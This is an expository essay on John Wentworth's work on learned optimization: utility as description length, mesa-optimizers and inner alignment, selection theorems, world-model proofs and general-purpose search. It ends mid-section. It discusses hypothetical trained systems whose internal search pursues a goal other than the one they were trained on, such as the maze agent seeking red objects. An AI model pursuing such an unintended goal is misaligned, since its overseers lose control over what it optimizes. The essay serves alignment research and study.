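# John Wentworth on learned optimization: selection theorems, general-purpose search and retargeting the search

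## Optimization described as compression

Learned optimization is the possibility that a machine-learning system produced by a search also runs a search of its own. Training a neural network is a search in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) to improve a score, until the network does well. The trained network may score well because it has many heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in some of the situations that came up in training, or because it has a goal and searches through possible actions for ones that achieve it. A network that searches in this way is called a mesa-optimizer.

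Between 2021 and 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), tried to make this distinction precise. In a series of essays, he asked what it takes for a trained system to contain an optimizer, why training might produce one, and whether people could then replace its goal. He began in February 2021 with a piece of information theory that doesn't involve neural networks.

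### What counts as an optimizer

Even if both kinds of network score well, the difference between them matters when the situation changes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, a loose collection of maze-running habits may flounder, while an agent that searches for routes to red things will competently plan its way to the wrong object.

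The same paper introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" (from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta") and gave the definition that later writers still quote. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The test concerns the algorithm the system runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said the definition focuses on mechanism because the paper was supposed to help answer how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to do without knowing what one looks like inside.

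Two alignment problems follow from the definition. Training improves a score called the base objective. A mesa-optimizer uses a mesa-objective in its own search, which nobody specifies and which is whatever happened to work in training. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. In the maze, rewarding the agent for reaching doors captured what the programmers wanted, so the agent's pursuit of red things is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people search and plan for goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

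(The terms have loosened since. In November 2025 Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, glossed inner alignment as making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that the good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. A bag of heuristics could fail that test too.)

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) acknowledges that it has no general and precise definition of "optimizer". It says that without one, and with so little visibility into networks, it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

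In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system by its behavior, as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A building crew sealed in a chamber with lumber, food and a blueprint qualifies, because it will produce a house even if someone knocks down a wall overnight. So does a tree, which keeps growing towards full size after losing a branch, and so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all end up. The bottle cap doesn't either, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set.

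Flint describes an optimizing system by how many disturbances it can absorb and whether a microscopic change could send it to a different target. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to another spot. Flint's definition doesn't require identifying which part of the system is doing the optimizing, a question he thinks has no answer for a tree.

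### From utilities to code lengths

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), which Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, quantifies the optimization in Flint's house example.

The number comes from coding theory. Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q" because "e" is far more common. The best code for a probability distribution P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. A code designed for one distribution uses more bits than necessary, on average, for another.

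Wentworth uses two distributions over X, the state of the world. The first, M1(θ), is a model of how the world will turn out, given some settings θ that can change. The second, M2, fixes the code, and nobody has to believe it. If M2 amounts to "there is probably a house here", then its code has short words for worlds with a house and long ones for worlds with a pile of lumber. Building the house shortens the description. So Wentworth defines optimizing as moving from θ to some new θ′ that lowers the expected description length,

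E[ −log P[X | M2] | M1(θ) ].

"Compressible" here always means compressible by M2. One commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, which is more complicated than a blank wall. Wentworth replied that one could pick an M2 with even longer words for blank walls. The choice of code specifies the goal, and a code can give complicated things shorter descriptions than simple ones.

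What has this to do with utility? In one direction, nothing needs proving: call log P[X | M2] a utility function, and whoever shortens the expected description raises expected utility. The other direction takes a small trick. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which option comes out best. So take any utility function u and look for constants α > 0 and β that make

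αu(X) + β = log P[X | M2], or equivalently P[X | M2] = e^β · e^(αu(X)).

These exponentials are never negative, so they are valid probabilities if they sum to 1, which setting β = −ln Σ e^(αu(X)) ensures. The expected description length is then −αE[u] − β, in nats (divide by ln 2 for bits). Since α is positive and β doesn't depend on θ, the θ that minimizes this length also maximizes expected utility. α can be any positive number; each value gives a different M2, but all of them rank the options identically.

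Suppose three possible states have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and α = ln 2. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 7, so M2 gives the states probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Their code lengths are about 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by exactly one bit. With α = ln 4, the probabilities would be 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and each extra unit would shorten the code by two bits.

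Ortega and Braun (2009) had proved this conversion twelve years earlier in *A conversion between utility and information*, with the same α and the same formula for β. They derived it by requiring that rewards be real numbers, add up across events, and be higher for more likely events. Only a multiple of the logarithm of probability meets all three requirements.

### Entropy and divergence

Wentworth's reason for rewriting utility this way is that information theory has a standard way to split the result:

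expected description length = H(X | M1) + D_KL(M1 || M2).

H is the entropy of the world under M1, the average length if one used the best code for M1 itself. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of extra bits that come from using M2's code instead. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (The post has the two models the other way round in the divergence, as Leon Lang suspected in a later review. The order matters. With the models reversed, the two terms no longer add up to the description length, and a world certain to be in the best state would come out infinitely far from M2.)

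The three-state example shows the problem with reading the split as two jobs: making the world more predictable and making it look like M2.

| | All three states equally likely | World exactly matches M2 | Best state certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.585 | 1.379 | 0 |
| Divergence from M2 (bits) | 0.222 | 0 | 0.807 |
| Expected description length (bits) | 1.807 | 1.379 | 0.807 |

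From the first world to the last, the description length falls by one bit while the divergence more than triples, so the world gets better but looks less like M2. Certainty of the best state scores better than a perfect match, so a utility maximizer who can achieve that certainty will never choose the match. An anonymous commenter made much the same complaint, that with enough control over the world only the entropy term matters. Wentworth partly agreed, but answered that the divergence still determines which state to be certain of.

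"Make the world look like M2" is therefore exact only when the entropy can't change. Wentworth had thermodynamics in mind as a case where it can't be reduced. For other cases, the post redescribes the situation so that the entropy stays fixed. For example, if the choice is between flipping a coin and rolling a die to settle some outcome, the coin carries 1 bit of entropy and the die about 2.585, so the choice changes the total. In the redescription, the coin flip and the die roll both happen regardless, X includes both results, and the choice only determines which one the outcome copies. The entropy is then about 3.585 bits either way. The enlarged M2 spreads its probability evenly over the added variables, which amounts to ignoring them.

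The same repair works on the table. A three-sided die is rolled in every world, and the outcome either copies the die or is always the best state. Entropy is 1.585 bits in both cases, and going from the first to the second lowers the divergence from 1.807 to 0.807 as utility rises. So the construction does what Wentworth wanted. It also makes the slogan much weaker than it sounds, because the world closest to the enlarged M2 is still the one where the best state is certain, and its outcomes are no more like the original M2 than before.

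### Objections

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the first serious problem in the comments. Many utility functions have no upper bound. For example, someone who only wants paperclips would always prefer a world with more of them. But a code length can't go below zero bits, so it is unclear how the two can be equivalent.

Wentworth replied that the problem never comes up with finitely many states, and that hugely negative utilities are harmless because they just give probabilities near zero. Large positive utilities, however, can make the sum in β infinite. (The sum can be infinite even for a bounded utility, for example if every whole number of paperclips is worth 1. Ortega and Braun's version assumes only that utility is bounded above, which isn't quite enough on an infinite set.) Wentworth's solution is to leave the distribution unnormalised, as an improper distribution. If the world is capped at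 n paperclips, the code length of a world with X of them is log Zₙ − αX, where Zₙ is the normalising sum. As n grows, the first term goes to infinity, but it is the same for every X, so one can drop it and still say how many more bits one world takes than another. Rohin Shah gave a simpler intuition, that the more paperclips there could be, the bigger the world must be, and the more bits there are to save.

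That preserves the comparisons, which are all a utility function provides, but it gives up the literal interpretation in which each state of the world has a description of some definite length.

A commenter, localdeity, objected to the title. If the world has 2^100 states and you hate a random quarter of them, getting everything you want only takes the world from 100 bits to about 99.58, and localdeity questioned whether that could be what optimization is. Wentworth called this a feature, because a goal that rules out so little is easy to satisfy, and satisfying it takes almost nothing away from other agents. Utilities also have no absolute size to compare the reduction against.

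But localdeity had a better example. Suppose someone has ten heavy rocks and a ten-by-ten wall of pigeonholes. Filling the top row takes much more work than filling the bottom row, yet both shrink the set of possibilities by the same amount. Wentworth answered that energy matters because it could have been used elsewhere, so the accounting has to cover the rest of the world too. localdeity replied with an example that includes the rest of the world. If someone drains a battery to turn one huge stone die to a chosen face, the waste heat leaves *more* possible states than before. Using the same energy to turn a thousand small dice gives a wildly different shrinkage. The exchange stopped there, and localdeity seems to have had the stronger argument. These examples don't affect the equivalence, which is about how options rank, but they do count against using bits saved as a general measure of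 effort or achievement.

Wentworth had guessed, at the end of the post, that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said it all already. Friston's theory, active inference, describes agents as acting to minimise expected free energy. It represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution over observations, in which the observations the agent prefers are more probable. *Active inference* (2019) builds that distribution by exponentiating a utility function and normalising, which is how Wentworth constructs M2. A commenter, mattmacdermott, pointed out that one term of expected free energy is exactly Wentworth's expected description length.

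*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) covers the case where the agent can see the full state of the world, and there expected free energy is the divergence alone. Friston's agent therefore minimises the second-to-last row of the table above, while Wentworth's optimizer minimises the bottom row, which includes the divergence as only one term. Given a choice between the first world and the last, Friston's agent takes the first, where all three states are equally likely, and Wentworth's optimizer takes the last. The value of α, which Wentworth could set to anything, also affects which world Friston's agent chooses. Raising α to ln 4 changes the divergences to 0.807 and 0.392, so the agent switches to the last world, where the state is certain.

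Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, worked out the general difference between the two objectives. They gave a simulated agent a preferred distribution with two peaks. When the agent maximised expected log probability, as Wentworth's optimizer does, it put all the probability on one sharp spike. When it minimised divergence, it reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. They suggest that this explains why people in experiments, choosing between an option that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time, often pick the worse one about a tenth of the time. The two objectives converge as the preferred distribution becomes more sharply peaked. Wentworth's guess therefore identified the right components, but the two objectives differ by an entropy term.

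### What the equivalence leaves out

The larger difficulty is that the compression account describes the world, while a mesa-optimizer is a kind of mechanism. In the example of the ball in the valley, if M2 has short words for "ball at the bottom", the ball's rolling shortens the expected description without any search. Wentworth makes the same point in the post, which allows for a physical system whose θ simply drifts the right way over time. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth added that neither M1 nor M2 is the optimizer's own model of anything, and that there "isn't even necessarily 'an optimizer' involved".

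If M2 can be chosen freely, almost anything counts as an optimizer. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) observes that any system that has settled down can be described as minimizing divergence, with whatever distribution it settled into as the target. Hubinger and colleagues had already made the same point about a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Applying the compression view to a network's internals doesn't help much either. *Searching for Search* gives the example of an image classifier, which narrows an enormous range of noisy pictures, layer by layer, to a single label. The classifier converges on a small target, but this isn't what people worried about mesa-optimizers have in mind.

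Two maze agents might both always reach the red door, one by searching for routes to red things and the other by following memorised habits. They would then produce the same M1, so they would have the same expected description length under every possible M2. New mazes might separate them if the habits fail there, but a large enough stock of habits would cover those mazes too.

Wentworth sketched a way to bring an optimizer back in by requiring that some part of the system determine θ, and do so successfully across many environments. Wentworth conjectured that there is probably a limit to how short such a part can make the expected description if θ doesn't depend on the rest of the environment. Getting below that limit would require θ to depend on the rest of the environment, and the part that sets θ would need something like knowledge. Wentworth made this conjecture in a comment thread in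 2021, and hoped in the next project to turn it into a proof that goes from outward behaviour to internal structure.

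## Selection theorems: inferring an agent's structure from what selected it

Wentworth turned that hope into a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (September 2021). He defined a selection theorem as a result about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process might be evolution, a market that bankrupts bad traders, or the training of a neural network. Wentworth expected the theorems to be most useful for understanding human values. They also bear on inner alignment, where he thought the main bottleneck was that nobody knew what sort of thing to look for inside a trained network.

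Wentworth borrowed the term "type signature" from programming to describe kinds of agent. A function's type signature specifies the types of its inputs and outputs. An agent's type signature has three parts. The representation is what the agent's components are, such as a goal or a world model, and what data structures can represent them. The interfaces are what passes between the components, and between them and the environment. The embedding is how this abstract description relates to the underlying neurons or transistors.

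*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a plain-language summary of the programme, illustrates the idea with robots that mop floors. One robot has a bad representation because its world model is just its current camera image. If you show it a photograph of another room, it behaves as if it were in that room. Another robot has a bad interface because it produces English instructions where it needs motor commands, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop". Embedding would be the question of which circuits in a robot, if any, are its world model.

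### What the existing theorems assume

Wentworth counted several older results as selection theorems, of which the coherence theorems are the best known. The same summary describes a robot that prefers polished floors until the floor is polished, and then prefers it unpolished, so it applies and strips polish forever. Coherence theorems generalise from cases like this. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. If a strategy isn't dominated, its choices match those of someone who has a probability distribution and a utility function and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Evolution and training should both select against waste, so they should favour agents that behave this way.

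The theorems assume that every choice is a bet with well-defined outcomes and that losses can be measured in something like money. Rohin Shah had argued before, and repeated in the comments, that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. You have to add an assumption, for instance that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Otherwise the polishing robot might be getting exactly what it wants. The conclusion is also only about behaviour, so a table that lists the right bet for every situation satisfies it as well as an agent that works the bets out.

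The Kelly criterion comes closest to describing selection directly. Suppose traders make a long series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth each time. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. Take an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which after 20 bets is about 38 times the starting sum, but the trader has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having anything left. The Kelly rule stakes 20% each time and typically grows the money by about 2% per bet. So we should expect the surviving rich traders in such a market to be Kelly bettors, whether or not there is a deeper reason to care about the logarithm of money.

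Neither result concerns anything inside the agent. Wentworth's own Gooder Regulator theorem comes closer to describing an agent's internals. It repairs a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby that people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the 1970 theorem shows only that the best controller responds deterministically, which it could do by taking the same action in every state. Wentworth added a memory M, in which the agent stores a compressed version of what it observes before it receives the information that determines what it needs to do. Selection rewards good outcomes and a small M. If the later information varies enough, the best M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior distribution, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to each state of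 the world after the observation.

For example, suppose the agent watches three flips of a coin with unknown bias. If its memory is limited, it does best to store only the number of heads. Heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads support the same conclusions about the coin, so storing the order would waste memory. But one head and two heads support different conclusions, and an agent that confused them would do worse on some later task.

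But the memory is there by assumption. The theorem starts from a diagram of which part passes what to which, and then justifies calling one part a model. (Even then, "model" is a little generous. A count of heads carries the same information as a list of probabilities, but it isn't one.)

Another assumption, easier to miss, is that an agent that refuses to swap two assets in either direction values them equally. Imagine a committee of two that holds one of three assets, and either member can veto a swap. Asset X is worth 3 to the first member and 1 to the second, Y is worth 1 and 3, and Z is worth 4 and 2. The committee will pay a little to swap X for Z, but it won't swap Y for Z, because the second member would lose. It also refuses to swap X for Y or Y for X. No single utility function can produce these choices, because X and Y would have to be equally good, and Z would then be better than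 both. Yet nobody can drain the committee's money through a cycle of swaps, because every swap it accepts leaves both members better off.

The coherence theorems implicitly assume that agents have no internal state, so their choices can't depend on what they already hold. Wentworth noticed the problem when he tried to apply the theorems to financial markets, which are very hard to exploit but don't behave like a single utility maximizer. If choices can depend on current holdings, undominated strategies look like committees of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accept only changes that hurt none of them. He proved this for the case without uncertainty and conjectured that it also holds with uncertainty.

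DragonGod reviewed the programme enthusiastically on LessWrong, comparing selection theorems to the proof that sorting a list by comparing pairs takes on the order of n log n steps on any computer. But DragonGod thought "agent" was too narrow a category. Base language models, which are trained only to predict text, are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might miss the systems that matter. DragonGod wanted theorems about whatever optimization produces. That seems right, particularly for learned optimizers, because a theorem that assumes an agent can't show that training will produce one.

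### From behaviour to internal structure

Wentworth was most interested in a question from Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, about whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (October 2021), Wentworth guessed that it does, at least for large systems that evolved in complex enough environments. He gave several informal reasons.

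One argument, which extends Hubinger and colleagues' case for expecting mesa-optimizers, is that selection should favour systems that defer decisions to runtime. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimization. Training can do some of that optimization in advance, but a choice made in training has to work in every environment the system will meet. If the best of 1,024 routes differs from maze to maze, and the walls are visible only from inside, the system has to choose its route after it arrives.

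This shows that a good system's behaviour has to depend on what it sees at runtime, but not that the system searches. The rule "keep to the left-hand wall" also uses runtime data, and it gets you out of any maze without loops. A table with an entry for every possible maze would work too. Ruling these out takes a further argument, that search is the more compact solution.

Wentworth's other reasons concern which solutions a selection process can find. At a broad optimum, small changes to the parameters barely reduce performance, so evolution or gradient descent can find it by chance. A robust optimum still works if the environment changes a little. He argued that both properties favour modular systems, whose parts interact through only a few variables. A trained network that stores its goal and its search process in different places is modular in this sense.

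For robustness, he cited simulations in which goals that vary in a modular way produce modular systems. In the standard example, from 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a grid four pixels wide and two high. When the goal kept switching between "a pattern on the left *and* the right" and "a pattern on the left *or* the right", the networks reportedly developed a separate module for each side. A team Wentworth mentored at the AI Safety Camp tried to reproduce this and mostly failed (their work is collected in *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, CallumMcDougall, 2022). Their networks came out non-modular whether or not the goal switched. They had simplified the selection method, so it wasn't an exact replication. They also suspected that repeating the same switch favours networks fine-tuned to that switch rather than robust ones.

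### The determinant argument

For broadness Wentworth gave a calculation, and it goes wrong. Near an optimum, a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian describes how sharply the loss (the error that training reduces) curves as the parameters change. Take two parameters and the matrix

[[2, c], [c, 2]].

Each 2 is the curvature when one parameter moves alone, and c is the interaction between the two parameters. The determinant is 4 − c², so it shrinks as the interaction grows. Wentworth read a large determinant as a sign of a broad peak and concluded that weak interactions, and therefore modularity, make peaks broad.

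But the determinant is the product of the curvatures, and high curvature makes a basin narrow, so more interaction gives a *broader* basin. Following the method in *Hessian and Basin volume*, the basin's volume varies as 1/√(4 − c²), which is 0.5 at c = 0, about 0.58 at c = 1, and about 1.6 at c = 1.9. At c = 2, the loss doesn't rise at all in one direction, because a change in one parameter exactly cancels a change in the other.

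When a commenter objected, Wentworth conceded that he might well have made a sign error that reversed the whole argument. The commenter suggested using the inverse of the matrix, whose determinant grows with breadth. The conclusion then holds if one also keeps the inverse's diagonal fixed. With those entries at 0.5, raising the off-diagonal ones from 0 to 0.4 cuts the volume from 0.5 to 0.3. The diagonal of the Hessian measures how much the loss rises when one parameter moves and the other stays put. The diagonal of the inverse measures how far one parameter can move while the other compensates. Whether interaction broadens or narrows a basin therefore depends on which diagonal is held fixed, and the argument contains no reason why training would hold either.

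In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, the modularity team then worked out what does determine breadth in networks that fit their training data perfectly. In these networks, the Hessian's entries measure how much the network's features overlap across the training data. A feature is roughly what one parameter multiplies on the way to the output. A basin is broad if the network has few independent features and they are small. In the two-parameter example, c close to 2 means that the two features are nearly the same. Breadth therefore favours simplicity and redundancy, and doesn't depend directly on modularity.

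Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the team, later helped to build a replacement. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) counts the directions in which a network's parameters can vary without changing the network's behaviour. Two parameters that are each free to vary alone may not be free to vary together. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both parameters are zero, changing either one leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Free directions in two modules that don't interact can't conflict like this, so they add up, and theory predicts that learning favours solutions with more free directions.

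This is much closer to another of Wentworth's original arguments, that a module's internals can vary in many ways as long as its interface stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and it holds only other things being equal. It leaves out any freedom in the connections between modules, and it could fail if low-loss solutions are mostly non-modular. According to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, breadth has also mostly fallen out of favour as a measure of how networks generalise. Even a proof that training favours modules would not show whether any of them is a search process.

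### The theorem Wentworth wanted

In 2022 the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof of what he took to be the programme's ultimate goal, a theorem that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system got larger or optimized harder. To win, someone had to state the theorem precisely and prove it before Wentworth did. A disproof also counted if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker version. The bounty was to fall to zero over about a year.

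In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth explained what would count as a solution. The steering has to be robust, a condition Kwa's statement had left out. A search process is a subsystem that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges no other information with the rest of the system. The world model must also be a separate subsystem. Proofs of behavioural equivalence don't count, which rules out the coherence theorems, and neither do proofs that assume the agent can see the full state of its environment.

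One commenter described a program that seems to be a counterexample to the conclusion. It starts with a rough plan, then repeatedly samples many possible world models, scores each against the evidence, and nudges the plan towards what would work in each model, in proportion to the scores. It should settle on the same plan as an agent that first builds a world model and then searches, but it never stores its overall beliefs about the world. A theorem with this conclusion therefore looks false unless it includes an assumption that rules out such programs. Assuming that selection favours efficiency might be enough, because the program generally needs more computation.

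The same discussion included the example of a computer that sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and makes more like them. The computer slowly steers the world, but it is hard to say where its world model is.

When Kwa returned to the programme about two years after it began, nobody had proved the theorem. Kwa still valued the idea that any coherence argument should reduce to a claim about selection, but had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. A six-person team at the AI Safety Camp worked on it in early 2024 but did not reach a conjecture precise enough to prove. They sketched an approach that would take all programs up to some length, keep those that do well across many environments, and show that the remaining programs become increasingly agent-like.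 The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, since a table covering every sequence of 30 yes-or-no observations needs over a billion rows.

The title of a December 2025 post, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, is close to what Wentworth conjectured in that 2021 comment thread about optimizers with no information about their surroundings.

### Proofs about world models

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved the closest results. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision and has a good policy for each of a large set of changes to its environment. The changes include forcing a variable to some value, shifting it, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's policies are optimal under all of these changes, then for almost all such problems they determine the complete causal structure of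 everything that affects its utility, along with the probabilities.

The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a machine will be on or off, and the machine is normally on with probability p. Someone turns the machine off in some fraction of cases and leaves it alone in the rest. An optimal agent switches from guessing "on" to guessing "off" when the chance of "on" falls to one half. If that happens when the machine is left alone 62.5% of the time, p must be 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. For agents that fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

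However, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers classifying an image but not walking through a maze, so it leaves out the situations where an agent has anything to plan.

Richens and colleagues removed that restriction a year later. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

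√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as an ideal one, goals of 101 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 10,001 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The error falls faster for agents that rarely fail. The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent will pick the one it is more likely to achieve.

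They tested a simplified version on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee gave no useful bound on the error, but the average error was low and fell with goal length at about the predicted rate. They also proved that long goals are essential, since the policy of an agent that cares only about the next state may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

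The proof shows that a certain kind of general competence requires knowledge of how the world works but, as Richens and colleagues state explicitly, it doesn't show that the agent uses that knowledge to plan. It concerns only the policy (the mapping from goals and histories to actions), and a planner and an enormous lookup table can have the same policy. Distinguishing them would require a premise about the size of the program, which neither DeepMind theorem has. The theorem also doesn't show that competent systems come to accept new goals, because it assumes an agent that takes goals as input. It would get no credit under Wentworth's rules, because it relies only on behaviour and assumes a fully visible environment.

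## General-purpose search and whether training produces it

The DeepMind theorems leave open whether competent agents plan. Wentworth had already argued informally that trained systems will, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (August 2022). The post starts with Benito, who works on LessWrong and had recently needed to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of these jobs only once, but did them decently. So people seem able to work out how to achieve almost any goal, and Wentworth wanted to know whether trained networks could too.

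### Goals in, plans out

Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would be computationally hopeless. The definition doesn't include gathering information, building a model of the world or carrying out the plan. Because the goal is an input, the process is retargetable, meaning that changing the goal changes the plan. It has no goal until something supplies one, so it could be part of a mesa-optimizer but isn't one by itself.

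The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. Wentworth wrote the post after discovering that people who doubted such search would appear in networks were picturing "babble and prune", generating whole candidate plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead rules out a huge number of plans with each thought. There are stores everywhere, so the choice of store can wait. Free time is scarce, so the planner checks the calendar first. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip should come at the end of the day.

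Leon Lang objected in the comments that even a computer that lists the open stores has to go through a database of all the stores to find them. Wentworth replied that going through every option is fine for small subproblems and terrible for large ones. A plan with six features and ten options for each has a million possible versions, but there are only 60 options to look at if the features can be settled one at a time.

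### A search through a small maze

Wentworth's standard example is A* ("A star"), a classic algorithm for finding routes. The version used in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) finds routes on a grid and keeps a list of squares it could explore next. For each square n, it adds g(n), the number of steps taken to get there, to h(n), an estimate of the steps remaining. It then explores the square with the lowest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). The estimate ignores walls, so it is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross.

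A grid has columns A to D and rows 1 to 3, and a wall fills square C1. The start is A1 and the destination is D1, on the other side of the wall.

| Square | Steps so far | Estimate to D1 | Total | Order explored | Estimate to A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1st | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2nd | 3 |
| A2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | never | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3rd | 2 |
| C2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4th | 3 |
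| D2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5th | 4 |
| D1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6th | 5 |
| B3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | never | 1 |

The search heads for B1, runs into the wall, and drops to B2. B2 ties with A2, and ties go to the square with the lower estimate. From B2 the search goes along row 2 and up to D1, making five steps in total. It never explores the bottom row. Ignoring walls can't make an estimate too high, so the route it returns is a shortest one.

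If the destination changes to A3, the same subtraction gives the estimates in the last column, and A2 now looks much better than B1. The search moves down instead of right and reaches A3 in two steps. The procedure made a new heuristic from the new destination, so nobody had to write one.

Ignoring the walls is an example of problem relaxation, which means dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. The grocery shopper does the same by considering only the calendar at first.

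The maze also shows why a search might call itself. Every route from A1 to D1 has to cross column C below the wall, so a search can plan by finding a route from A1 to C2 and another from C2 to D1. The same procedure can find both, but a procedure with D1 built in as its goal could find only the second.

Wentworth also claimed that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Wall-free distance is useful for finding a path between any two squares in this grid, but it would be a bad guide in a building full of lifts. One reason Wentworth gave is that the same few constraints, such as time and money, limit most of what anyone does in a given environment. The other is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary variables,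 many different goals will require controlling those variables.

This is plausible within a family of goals. But Wentworth pointed out that wall-free distance is no help in moderating an online debate, so a general process needs a way to make heuristics for very different problems. Relaxation is one such method, but it doesn't specify which constraints to drop, and Lang suspected that choosing them already takes a good sense of how the problem divides up. Four years later, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still describes it as hard to design accurate heuristics that work across domains for open-ended reasoning by language models.

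### Why training might favour it

Wentworth first argues that a system trained on many kinds of problem can't store a separate answer for each, so it needs general abilities. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis made this argument much stronger. Agents in the real world keep meeting new kinds of problem, for which they can't have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, selection directly favours generality. Wentworth agreed that this point was important and missing from the post. But a general method doesn't have to involve search. For example, following the left-hand wall solves many mazes without it.

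The next premise is that training favours compact solutions, because they leave more parameters free to vary and are therefore easier to find. Training should then favour a few general pieces that the network can reuse over many specialised ones. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that a mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it produces.

Finally, recursively breaking problems into subproblems is useful in nearly every domain, and it requires a search process that accepts whatever subgoal comes up. A single such process is more compact than a separate one for each subgoal, so training should favor retargetable search.

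Wentworth concluded that we should expect general-purpose search in trained systems if the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varied enough. In a related post, he wrote that dangerous intelligence might require retargetable search. No one has proved that capable systems must contain such search.

### Short programs and cheap programs

Ivan Vendrov had disputed the compactness premise shortly before Wentworth's post, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). The usual measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs the task. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles the list until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

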